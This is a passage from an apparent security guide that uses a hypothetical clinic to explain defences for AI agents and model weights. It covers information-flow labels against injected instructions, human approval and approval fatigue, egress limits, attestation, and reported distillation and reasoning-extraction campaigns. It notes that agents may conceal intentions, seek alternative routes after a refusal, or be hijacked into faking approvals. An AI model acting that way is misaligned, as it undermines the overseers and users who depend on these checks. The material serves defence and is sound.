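To decide whether the summary may go to nurse A, the gateway needs the recipient's name and the list of people allowed to read the summary. It doesn't need the text of the notes, the agent's reasoning or an interpretation of the summary. The gateway can take the labels from information other systems already hold. The record system lists who may open each note, and an email's readers include at least its sender and recipients. Microsoft worked with GitHub on a similar method for program code, which labels files from public repositories as public and untrusted, and files from private repositories as private and trusted.

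The clinic can therefore enforce these rules without keeping any reasoning logs. The May 2026 guidance recommends that operators monitor internal reasoning partly to detect deception, but these rules stop an agent from sending the summary to A even if it conceals its intentions. The quarantined model reads the emails only to do the task the doctor asked for, and nobody has to store what it read.

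The source of data is an imperfect guide to whether it can be trusted. A receptionist may save an outside referral letter into the patient's file, and if everything in the record system counts as trusted, a hidden instruction in the letter is trusted too. The clinic has to label the letter as external when it arrives and keep the label with it in storage, including in any memory the agent keeps between sessions.

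Labels also create new information about people. If a record's permitted readers are an oncologist and a palliative-care nurse, the list suggests a diagnosis even to someone who cannot see the record. Microsoft's prototype sends labels with each tool call as a list of the permitted readers' user IDs, so the company that runs the tool may learn which staff share which information. Microsoft's framework also records the labels and the decision for each call. A year of these records at the clinic would show who works with whom and which patients they have in common.

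The clinic can reduce this exposure by checking labels in its own gateway and removing them before a call goes to an outside service. A label can refer to "readers of record 1182" instead of listing names. The gateway can also log that it blocked a message under the permitted-flow rule without listing everyone who could have received it.

Labels follow data that the agent passes on, but they don't cover everything an observer might infer. Costa and colleagues prove that their method controls explicit flows, in which data moves into a message or a file. It doesn't control implicit flows, in which the agent's choice of action reveals information. For example, if an agent calls an HIV specialist only after a positive test, the call reveals the result. The researchers considered a stricter guarantee that would cover such cases but rejected it because, once an agent had opened anything confidential,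 it would have ruled out almost every tool with publicly visible effects.

### Label creep

The main objection to information-flow control is that labels only get stricter, a problem called *label creep*. Suppose an agent opens three records in one session, with permitted readers {B, C, D}, {C, D, E} and {E, F}. After the second record, only C and D may receive what the agent writes, and after the third, nobody may. *APPA* proves that, under its own labels, a run can only become more restricted until its label stops changing. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that label creep may make agents unusable unless someone devises safe rules for relaxing labels.

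*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) tested how far an organisation could avoid the problem by arranging its agents so that sensitive data passes through fewer of them. The study used a simulator without a language model, which made it possible to run ten million task executions on each arrangement.

Each task in the simulator is a set of tool calls, some of which need the output of others. The simulator distributes the calls among several agents and marks some of the calls as sensitive. An agent is labeled sensitive if it makes a sensitive call or receives information from a labeled agent, and it keeps the label until the task ends. If a labeled agent has no direct link to the agent that needs its information, the information passes through other agents, which also acquire the label.

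Gregory and colleagues measure the loss of usefulness as

L = (tool calls that introduce or run under the sensitive label) / (all tool calls).

Each layout is compared with a baseline in which agents have exactly the direct links that the task needs. If 12 of 20 calls are sensitive under some layout and 11 are under the baseline, then L is 0.60 for the layout and 0.55 for the baseline, so the layout's excess loss is 0.05.

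With five agents and a task of 20 calls, four of them sensitive, the excess was about 5 percentage points for a star, where everything passes through a central agent, about 4 for a hierarchy and about 3 for a ring. A mesh, which links every agent to every other, matched the baseline. Across nine layouts, loss fell as the share of possible links in use rose (rank correlation −0.96) and grew with the average distance between agents (0.87).

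These correlations compare rankings of only nine layouts and largely follow from the simulator's assumption that every agent on a route keeps the label, so they are weaker evidence than they look. They still support linking agents directly and giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents, and the second step lowered the loss in every layout. Using more agents also helped, but a full mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links to watch, and agents could use any of them to combine what they know. Five agents need 10 links, and the clinic's 30 would need 435.

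A better layout can't eliminate label creep, because even the baseline loses calls. If the task is to summarise a patient's record and send the summary, the call that sends it depends on the record however the clinic arranges its agents. A better layout can remove only the losses above the baseline, which were a few percentage points in the four-call test.

The measure probably overstates the practical damage, because it counts every call under the sensitive label as a loss, including calls that the rules would allow. An agent that sends a patient's summary to the treating doctor adds to L even though the message arrives. Gregory and colleagues describe L as a proxy and plan to measure real agents next. The clinic could prevent much of the creep by using a separate session for each patient, since records that never share a context don't restrict each other.

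### Tracking what the model used

Another response is to remove labels that spread unnecessarily. An agent may read three records and use only one, yet its answer gets the labels of all three. Costa and colleagues mention a method that finds the messages that influenced an answer and has the model write the answer again from those alone, so that the new answer needs only those messages' labels.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks inside the model instead. The tool estimates which inputs affected the output by examining attention, the weights that determine how strongly a model draws on each earlier part of its text. In model calls from 2,103 groups of related open-source projects, 12–14% of the inputs did not affect the output. When set to miss about 1% of the inputs that did affect the output, the tool removed 43.9–65.6% of the unnecessary labels. For every 100 inputs, it therefore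 removed roughly 5 to 9 unnecessary labels and about one necessary label. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past the trusted-action check.

The gain has two drawbacks. The check now depends on a model's internal state, although the clinic could discard the attention data as soon as it had the result. The guarantee is also now only statistical. Xu and colleagues prove that weak attention to an input can't establish that the model ignored it, and their 1% limit holds only if new calls resemble the ones they used for calibration, which an attacker has good reason to avoid. Since at least 86% of the inputs in their sample did affect the output, even perfect tracking would leave most labels in place.

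### Declassification and its risks

Some data has to reach people who couldn't read the original. The clinic sends letters to outside laboratories and reports flu cases to the health authority. *Declassification* is an authorised decision to relax a confidentiality label for such a purpose. (Endorsement is the equivalent for untrusted data and usually needs a person's approval.)

A release is safer when it is narrow. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, ties each release to one sender, one recipient, the exact content, the versions of its sources and the current policy, and lets the agent use it only once. If a doctor approves a letter to a laboratory, the agent can't change a sentence afterwards or send the letter to a second address. For the flu report, a short program could count the cases and release only the total, so no language model handles the records.

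An injected instruction must not be able to trigger a release of data. Microsoft's example policy for a chat tool lets an agent share data with new readers only if it chose to do so in a trusted context. Otherwise, the agent must ask the user. This treats any release chosen in a trusted context as intentional, but a model can misread an honest request and pick the wrong recipient. Kolluri and colleagues left general declassification out of their agent because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation, and they preferred to have a person approve individual calls.

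Several designs use a language model to decide whether to allow a message or action. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model compares the proposed message with the protected records and allows it only if it finds no connection in meaning. *GIF* (2026) estimates how much each protected word influenced the output, then has a model allow or deny the action. Both could allow a harmless message about printer paper that plain labels would block. But the deciding model has to read the confidential material, and like any model that makes access decisions, it can be mistaken or misled. *Agent libOS* uses such classifiers only to block an action or refer it to a person.

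Releases that are harmless individually can reveal private information when combined. If the clinic reports 13 flu cases on Monday and 14 on Tuesday, and only one patient was tested in between, the two totals reveal that the patient had flu. A series of yes-or-no answers can also reveal a lot, since 20 of them can distinguish more than a million possibilities (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). The clinic can limit both risks by reporting weekly, withholding small counts and capping the number of answers an agent may extract from any one record.

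No label controls what a recipient does later. Doctor B may read the summary and then tell nurse A what the therapy note says. The gateway can't prevent that conversation, so the clinic has to rely on professional confidentiality, as it did before it had agents.

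## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Rules and labels settle most requests automatically, but they also block some work the clinic wants done, such as paying a genuine invoice after the agent has read an outside email. A person can check the invoice and approve the payment, but someone who has to answer a hundred such requests a day will probably stop checking them.

### What approval is for

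A person's approval is most useful for actions that nobody can reverse, that would do serious damage if wrong, or that no written rule covers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking actions in a fixed order. Deny rules run first and always take precedence, allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and a person decides on the rest. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the same arrangement for network access by Codex, its programming agent. Codex can reach expected destinations, can't reach unwanted ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

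The clinic's version could look like this:

| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Open the record of a patient on today's list | Allow |
| Pay a registered supplier up to €5,000, within the totals | Allow |
| Pay a larger invoice, or pay one after reading outside email | One person |
| Book appointments that an outside email asks for | One person |
| Add a supplier, delete a database, export model weights or change an access rule | Two people |
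| Send patient records to an address that is not on the approved list | Refuse |

The last row protects against mistakes by tired approvers, because the gateway never shows them those requests. The clinic can also take actions out of the middle rows by making those actions reversible. If the file server keeps deleted documents for 30 days, an agent can delete a document without asking.

### How often people click through

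When people are asked for approval frequently, they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to a plan than to a single command, although they may reject a plan simply because they want something else.

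In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the research company running the study replaced one approval prompt partway through a coding session with one for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto Mode, the language-model monitor in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that Auto Mode let through, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

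Anthropic published these results to justify making Auto Mode the default. The testers also worked in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk, so people protecting their own work might do better.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted area where Codex can work freely. The other 720 would have interrupted a user for approval, but a second agent reviewed them instead, approving 713 and refusing 7. After the refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Trębacz and colleagues say the ratios depend on the work and the settings, and that attackers can mislead the reviewing agent. OpenAI advises users who see too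 many routine requests to adjust the sandbox's boundary before relying on the reviewer to approve them.

Some users turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports and finds that human review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

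Attention may also decline over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, and the study had no direct measure of its quality. Reviewing code also takes longer than answering a permission prompt.

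People outside the software industry have similar trouble. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who were asked to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the excess actions. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and blocked only about 40% of the excess actions. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group.

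Some of those approvals may have been sincere, since a participant might welcome an unrequested call to the airport. Recruitment for the standing-rules group also continued after random assignment ended. Even so, the result is a reason for the clinic to write firm rules centrally instead of asking each employee to choose. The clinic also shouldn't let software learn new permissions from past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on the experience of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than a preference.

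### Measuring how often an agent interrupts

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of how much an agent depends on people. Let vᵢ be the number of times the agent needs a person's decision during task i. The first measure, human-in-the-loop (HITL) load, is the total over completed tasks:

HITL load = sum of vᵢ over all completed tasks.

The second is the task completion rate with at most k interventions:

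TCR@k = (completed tasks with vᵢ ≤ k) / (all tasks).

Suppose the clinic gives an agent four tasks. It completes three, with 0, 1 and 10 interventions, and fails the fourth. The HITL load is 11, TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50% and TCR@10 is 75%. The load ignores failed tasks, so an agent that often fails can appear to need little human input. Both measures also assume that the person always agrees to what an honest task requires, so they don't measure how well people respond to interruptions.

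Kolluri and colleagues used these measures to test PRUDENTIA, their version of FIDES in which the planning model is given the labels and rules. Before opening text that FIDES has hidden, the model must explain why it needs the text and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards. It can then ask a person to *endorse* the text, which means relabelling it from untrusted to trusted. If the model only needs to summarise the text for the user, it can open the text without asking, because no later action will require a trusted context.

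The table compares FIDES with PRUDENTIA on the AgentDojo tasks, using averages over five runs.

| Model | HITL load: FIDES, PRUDENTIA | Completed with no interventions | Completed with any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8, 23.8 | 50.3%, 42.5% | 56.3%, 61.4% |
| o3-mini | 18.8, 16.4 | 50.1%, 59.1% | 64.3%, 69.8% |
| o4-mini | 36.8, 19.2 | 53.2%, 59.4% | 75.7%, 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3, 7.3 | 57.1%, 72.7% | 78.9%, 80.0% |

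The paper's headline results come from the two middle rows, where PRUDENTIA reduced the load by a factor of up to 1.9 and completed up to 9 percentage points more tasks without intervention. The improvements were much larger with GPT-5, at a factor of 5.7 and 15.6 points. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA interrupted more often than FIDES and finished fewer tasks alone. The method therefore seems to need a model that can plan around the rules. It also costs more to run, averaging 3.9 cents per banking task on GPT-4o, compared with 1.5 cents for FIDES.

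On the WASP browser tasks, PRUDENTIA needed no human interventions, while a simple agent that asked for approval before every consequential action averaged 1.0 to 3.7 per task, depending on the model and website.

### One decision or ten

Endorsement saves the most effort when one document leads to many actions. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list. Similarly, a hospital might email the clinic a list of ten follow-up appointments for an agent to book. If the agent opens the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and a person has to approve each booking. If a receptionist endorses the email first, the agent can make all ten bookings after that one decision.

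One wrong endorsement therefore admits all ten. It may admit more, because the whole email becomes trusted. If a line in white type also tells the agent to pay a registered supplier, the trusted-action rule no longer stops the payment. Only the limits in the PAY rule and the agent's own permissions could still stop it.

Suppose all ten items are harmful and the receptionist misses a problem 20% of the time. If she approves items separately and her mistakes are independent, an average of two get through. The chance that at least one gets through is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but the chance that all ten do is about one in ten million. If a single endorsement covers all ten, the average is still two, but there is a 20% chance that all ten get through and an 80% chance that none do. In practice, ten prompts in a row would make her less careful, so separate approvals may let through more than two on average.

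The clinic can get most of the benefit of endorsement by having the receptionist approve a list of actions instead of the email. The quarantined model extracts each patient, date and time into fixed fields, and the gateway shows her the ten bookings together. After she approves them, the gateway allows only those ten, once each, so a payment instruction hidden in the email fails. The email stays untrusted throughout. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a related method, in which a person approves a whole plan instead of each step. The clinic's list works only if the agent can state every action in advance, so endorsement is still useful when later steps depend on earlier results.

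### What a sound approval contains

EU rules require the authentication code for an online payment to be tied to the amount and the payee, both of which the payer must see. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) extends this principle to everything an agent does. It requires that a hijacked agent be unable to produce the approval, and that the approval cover exactly the action that takes place.

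Suppose the accounts agent asks to pay a large invoice. The payments manager could see this on her phone:

```
PAY €14,200 to Meyer Medical Supplies

Invoice:        2231, ultrasound probe
Account:        ending 3391, from the supplier register
Asked for by:   accounts agent, for the purchasing manager
Why you:        above the €5,000 limit
Can be undone:  no, once the bank releases the money
Approval:       this payment only, until 14:20
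```

The gateway writes this card from the actual request. If the agent adds an explanation, the gateway puts it in a separate box marked as unverified. When the manager approves, her phone signs a fingerprint of the full request, and the gateway carries out its stored copy. Changing the account number would change the fingerprint and invalidate the approval. The gateway marks the approval as used so that it can't pay the invoice twice, and it rejects the approval after 14:20. A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat would not be enough, because a hijacked agent may be able to write there too.

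The same card should appear when a clerk requests the payment, since a thief may be using her account. The gateway should also limit the number of pending requests and merge duplicates, so that nobody can get an approval by sending requests until the manager gives in. A refusal must also cover other routes to the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for alternative paths after a refusal. The PAY totals would stop an agent from splitting €14,200 into three smaller payments.

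Showing the approver an action's exact details is not enough if the danger lies in an earlier step. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right. The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who each judged six harmful and six legitimate requests.

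| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen would show that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, next to the user's instruction to send only totals. It also links this statement to the recorded steps behind it so the reviewer can check it. Its advantage over the plain log is uncertain, because each screen had only 20 users and the adjusted difference ranged from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When harm depended on several linked steps, both screens let through 7 of 30 requests.

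Even with the best screen, people let through almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Half of all requests in the study were harmful, whereas nearly all requests at the clinic will be legitimate, so people there may be less alert. If 30 agents each ask for ten approvals a day, and each approval takes 33 seconds, somebody spends 2 hours and 45 minutes a day on them. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software block the violations it can establish and send people the cases where it lacks evidence.

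The clinic should also check that its approvers are reviewing requests carefully. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a request, and checking a sample of their decisions. It also describes tests in which reviewers receive a wrong but harmless proposal that the system will block even if they approve it. The clinic can run these checks using the times and results of approvals, without recording the manager's screen.

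### Two people for the gravest actions

*Separation of duty* means dividing a dangerous action so that no single subject can complete it. For the actions in the clinic's two-person row, both approvals must cover the same fingerprint, and neither approver may be the person who made the request or started the agent. Otherwise, an administrator could have his agent ask to delete the backups and then give one of the two approvals himself.

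If each approver let through 24.2% of harmful requests, and their mistakes were independent, 5.9% of harmful requests would get past both (0.242²). The real figure will be higher if each assumes the other has checked. Two-person approval takes two people's time, so the clinic should keep it for actions that happen a few times a month.

### Emergency access

Waiting for approval can be dangerous. If a patient collapses in the waiting room, the nearest doctor may need to know his allergies and medicines, but the READ rule blocks her access because he isn't on her list. For such cases, healthcare organisations use *break-glass* access, named after the glass over a fire alarm. The US HIPAA Security Rule requires the providers it covers to have an emergency access procedure.

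At the clinic, the refusal screen can offer the doctor an emergency button. She picks a reason from a short list, and the gateway immediately gives her read-only access to that one patient's record for one hour and alerts the clinic's privacy officer. Agents can't use the button, because a hidden instruction could cause an agent to claim a false emergency.

The privacy officer reviews every use by the end of the next working day. She needs the doctor's name, the patient's name, the time and the reason. She can then check the reception log to see whether the patient was in the building at that time, and she doesn't need to open the medical record. If the details don't match, she asks the doctor to explain.

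The review can discourage misuse, but it can't undo a breach of confidentiality. It also becomes a routine click if people use the button constantly. Five emergencies a month are easy to examine, but 40 a day probably mean the READ rule is too narrow, perhaps because the appointment list leaves out walk-in patients.

The clinic also has to plan for the gateway failing. Refusing every payment request during a failure is reasonable, but refusing every request for medical records could harm patients. Doctors could keep working from a separate read-only copy of the allergies and medicines of that day's patients, with a paper sheet to record who looked at what.

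Payments, deletions and exports of model weights rarely have to happen within minutes, so they don't need an emergency override. Repairs may be urgent, though. If the identity server fails at night, the administrators may be unable to log in to fix it. The clinic can keep one recovery account that doesn't depend on that server, give each half of its password to a different person in a sealed envelope, and change the password after every use.

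## Protecting model weights and model behaviour from theft

The clinic requires two people to approve any export of its language model's weights. A thief will try to bypass this approval, and may be able to copy the model's behaviour without the weights.

A thief can steal the model by copying the 140 GB file that holds its weights. He can then run an exact copy on his own computers, without the clinic's rules, and the clinic can't cancel the file as it would a stolen password. A thief can also send the model many questions and train a second model on the answers. The second model only approximates the original, but the thief needs only an account to make it. The two thefts need different defences because the weights rarely have to leave the clinic, while the answers have to reach whoever asked.

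### Few copies and few people

The clinic should first find every copy of the weights. Besides the copy in use, there may be backups, versions saved during training, and a forgotten copy that an engineer made for a test. In *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, but expects this to become less common. The clinic needs one copy on the server that runs the model and one encrypted backup. Engineers can test the model by sending it questions, without copying the weights.

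The program that runs the model has to read the weights file, but almost all staff and agents need access only to that program. When the clinic counts who could take the weights, it has to include the server's administrators, who can usually read everything in the server's memory. If the clinic rents the server, it also has to count the hosting company's technicians.

Two-person authorisation covers the few cases in which someone needs the weights file. The same rule must also protect anything someone could use to get round it, such as the list of approvers and the program that runs the model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, published in May 2025, describes a similar arrangement. The company had introduced more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to weights, stricter management of changes to its systems, and lists of the only programs that staff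 computers may run.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

Anthropic's controls also limit egress, the data leaving a protected system. This works because model weights are much larger than answers. A reply of 2,000 characters is about 2 KB. If the clinic's staff and agents ask for 20,000 replies a day, the server sends out 40 MB, which is 1/3,500 the size of the weights.

The time needed to steal the file is its size divided by the permitted transfer rate. A 140 GB file is 1,120 gigabits, so sending it over a connection that carries 1 gigabit a second takes about 19 minutes. A thief can shorten this by first storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, which reduces the file to 35 GB, often with little loss of quality.

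| Permitted rate | Full file, 140 GB | Compressed file, 35 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 19 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1 GB a day | 140 days | 35 days |
| 100 MB a day | 1,400 days | 350 days |

The gateway only has to count bytes to enforce the limit. The thief may encrypt the file, split it into thousands of messages or hide pieces of it in the model's replies, but every piece still adds to the count. The clinic can therefore apply the limit without reading its nurses' questions.

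A daily limit delays the theft, and the clinic has to notice the thief in the meantime. Weights don't expire, so a thief who takes 1 GB a day unnoticed has the full file on day 140. Using the whole allowance would raise the server's traffic to 25 times its normal level, which a simple alarm can catch. If he took only 40 MB a day to avoid notice, he would still double the usual traffic, and even the compressed file would take him 875 days. The backup store can have a stricter limit that never resets.

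Anthropic called its egress limits preliminary. It expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected, even after breaking into much of the company's network. It also reported that setting the limits had forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems. A large provider has a harder problem than the clinic because its legitimate replies add up to much more data. A service that sends 500 million replies a day, at 2 KB each, sends out about 1 TB daily, or seven times the size of the clinic's file. It would need a limit on each machine, but a thief who controlled many machines could take a different piece from each.

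When the clinic moves its model to a new server, someone has to lift the transfer limit, and at full speed a thief could copy the whole file in 19 minutes. The clinic can reduce this risk by using a separate connection that reaches only the new server. Any change to the limit should require two people, because an administrator who can raise it alone can expose the model to theft at any time. The limit also has to apply to the combined total for all outbound connections. If ten connections each allow 1 GB a day, copying the full file takes 14 days instead of 140.

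A daily limit on outgoing network data doesn't stop someone from walking out with the backup disk, but encryption protects the disk if the clinic keeps the key elsewhere. Some secrets are also too small for the limit to protect. If the clinic adapted a freely available model by training a 400 MB add-on, a thief could copy the add-on out in under ten hours at 1 GB a day and download the rest legally. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) makes a similar point about know-how, which can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

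### Confidential computing and attestation

Encryption protects a file on a disk, but an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights into memory to use them, and an administrator can read that memory. *Confidential computing* uses hardware that closes a program's memory to everyone else on the machine, including the administrator. The clinic then has to make sure that it gives the decryption key only to a protected machine running the right program. It can do this through *attestation*, a cryptographic proof, rooted in hardware, of which software a machine is running:

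1. The manufacturer builds a private signing key into the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the protected program starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of its code. The program creates a fresh key pair of its own.
3. The clinic's key server sends a random number. The chip signs this number together with the fingerprint and the program's public key.
4. The key server checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on its list of approved programs. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old reply.
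5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the key to the weights so that only this program can open it. The program then loads the weights into protected memory.

If an administrator adds a line to the program to make it copy the weights to a disk, the program's fingerprint changes and the key server does not send the key. The graphics processors that do most of the model's calculations need the same protection, since their memory also holds the weights.

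Attestation establishes which program is running but not whether it is safe. An approved program with a flaw may still let an attacker in, and anyone who controls the list of approved programs can add a malicious one. Researchers have also broken several designs of protected hardware, often with physical access to the machine. Confidential computing still protects users as well as the weights, because the questions that staff send to the model can stay in protected memory, where the administrator can't read them.

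### What laboratories say about their own security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND, sets out five levels of security for weights. A system at level 1 can withstand amateurs, and one at level 2 professionals who attack opportunistically. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, and level 4 the ordinary operations of leading state hackers. Level 5 should withstand a state that has made stealing the weights a top priority. The report identifies 38 distinct attack methods, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

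The speaker in *Security* noted that laboratories don't publish where they stand on this scale. Anthropic uses its own levels, and it designed its May 2025 controls for AI Safety Level 3 to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. *Responsible scaling policy v3*, an unofficial summary of the company's February 2026 announcement, cites the RAND report's view that robust protection against state-level attackers is "currently not possible" and would need help from the national security community.

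In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as of May 2026, Anthropic hoped to remain "highly protected against most attackers" who try to steal weights, but said it couldn't guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It aimed to complete a major hardening of its internal systems by July 2027. After early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks, which would cut the weights off from outside connections, were feasible within one to two years. These are the company's own assessments, and their claim is modest. They don't include a RAND security level that a customer could compare with another laboratory's.

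The roadmap also includes a goal of "eyes on everything" by January 2027. Anthropic wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by staff and AI systems. It gives theft and sabotage as reasons. Egress limits can't detect an insider who corrupts a model during training, so a company that trains frontier models has a better argument for such monitoring than the clinic does. The clinic runs a finished model and can detect tampering with the weights by comparing the file's fingerprint with the original's.

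### Reconstructing a model from its answers

Protecting the weights doesn't restrict people who can query the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key for Anthropic's models. The models they reached included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, but nobody took any weights.

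*Extraction* is an attempt to reconstruct a model from its answers. In the strictest form, the attacker calculates some of the actual weights. At its last step, a language model gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It computes

z = Wh,

where h is a list of d numbers that represents the text so far, W is a table of weights, and z holds one score for each of V possible tokens. Suppose V is 100,000 and d is 8,000. Each list of scores then has 100,000 entries, but all the lists lie in a space of only 8,000 dimensions. An attacker who collects slightly more than 8,000 varied lists can find d, and can work out W up to an unknown change of coordinates. W would contain 800 million of the clinic model's 70 billion parameters, or about 1%. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), used this approach to recover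 the final layer of two small OpenAI models.

*Distillation* trains one model on another's outputs so that it acquires the other's abilities, without needing the original weights. Developers commonly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Someone who distils a competitor's model without permission usually buys or steals access to it and saves the answers as training data.

Token probabilities, which a model calculates from its scores, make both kinds of copying easier. Suppose a model gives "ibuprofen" a 55% chance of being the next word and "paracetamol" a 40% chance. A service that returns probabilities reveals both figures in one reply. If it returns only the chosen word, an attacker must ask the same question about 370 times to measure the 40% to within 5 percentage points. Withholding probabilities therefore means that extraction takes many more queries, but it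 also stops honest customers from using them to find low-confidence answers. It doesn't prevent distillation, because ordinary text is enough to train on.

A model's reasoning text is more valuable for training than its final answer alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) explains that Claude returns a summary of its reasoning and an encrypted reference to the full version. The company says that one laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for getting the full reasoning, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Two Chinese companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, allegedly saved the encrypted references and got Claude to turn them back into reasoning in a new session. Anthropic has since stopped new accounts from altering the messages that come before the reasoning. Returning only a summary also keeps the full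 reasoning from honest customers, although they can still check an agent's actions without it.

### Why a quota on each account is not enough

The simplest defence against distillation is a quota. Suppose the clinic sells access to its model to neighbouring practices and allows each account 100 questions a day. The clinic can enforce this by counting each account's questions, without reading any questions or answers. Somebody who wanted 150,000 answers would need 1,500 days with one account, but only three days with 500 accounts.

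According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), much larger distillation campaigns were already under way by then. In February, the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of obtaining more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report's totals for five companies add up to about 190 million exchanges, including over 151 million for Alibaba and over 23 million for Moonshot between May and July. The increase may reflect more copying, better detection or both.

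The table below divides some of this traffic by the number of accounts and days. The spring figures for Alibaba come from a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators in June, as described by Kundu in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. The rest come from the September report.

| Campaign alleged by Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
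|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, one ten-day period | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Under 6 |

A quota of 100 a day would have slowed Zhipu and Alibaba's busiest day, but an average account in the other three cases would have stayed far below it. Stopping Moonshot's average account would have taken a quota of five a day, which a doctor might use up in a morning. Some accounts were probably much busier than these averages.

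The figures are also allegations by Anthropic, which says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata and, in some of the February cases, evidence from other companies. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and cites the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

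US officials have made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a White House warning in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), named six companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train two of its own, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

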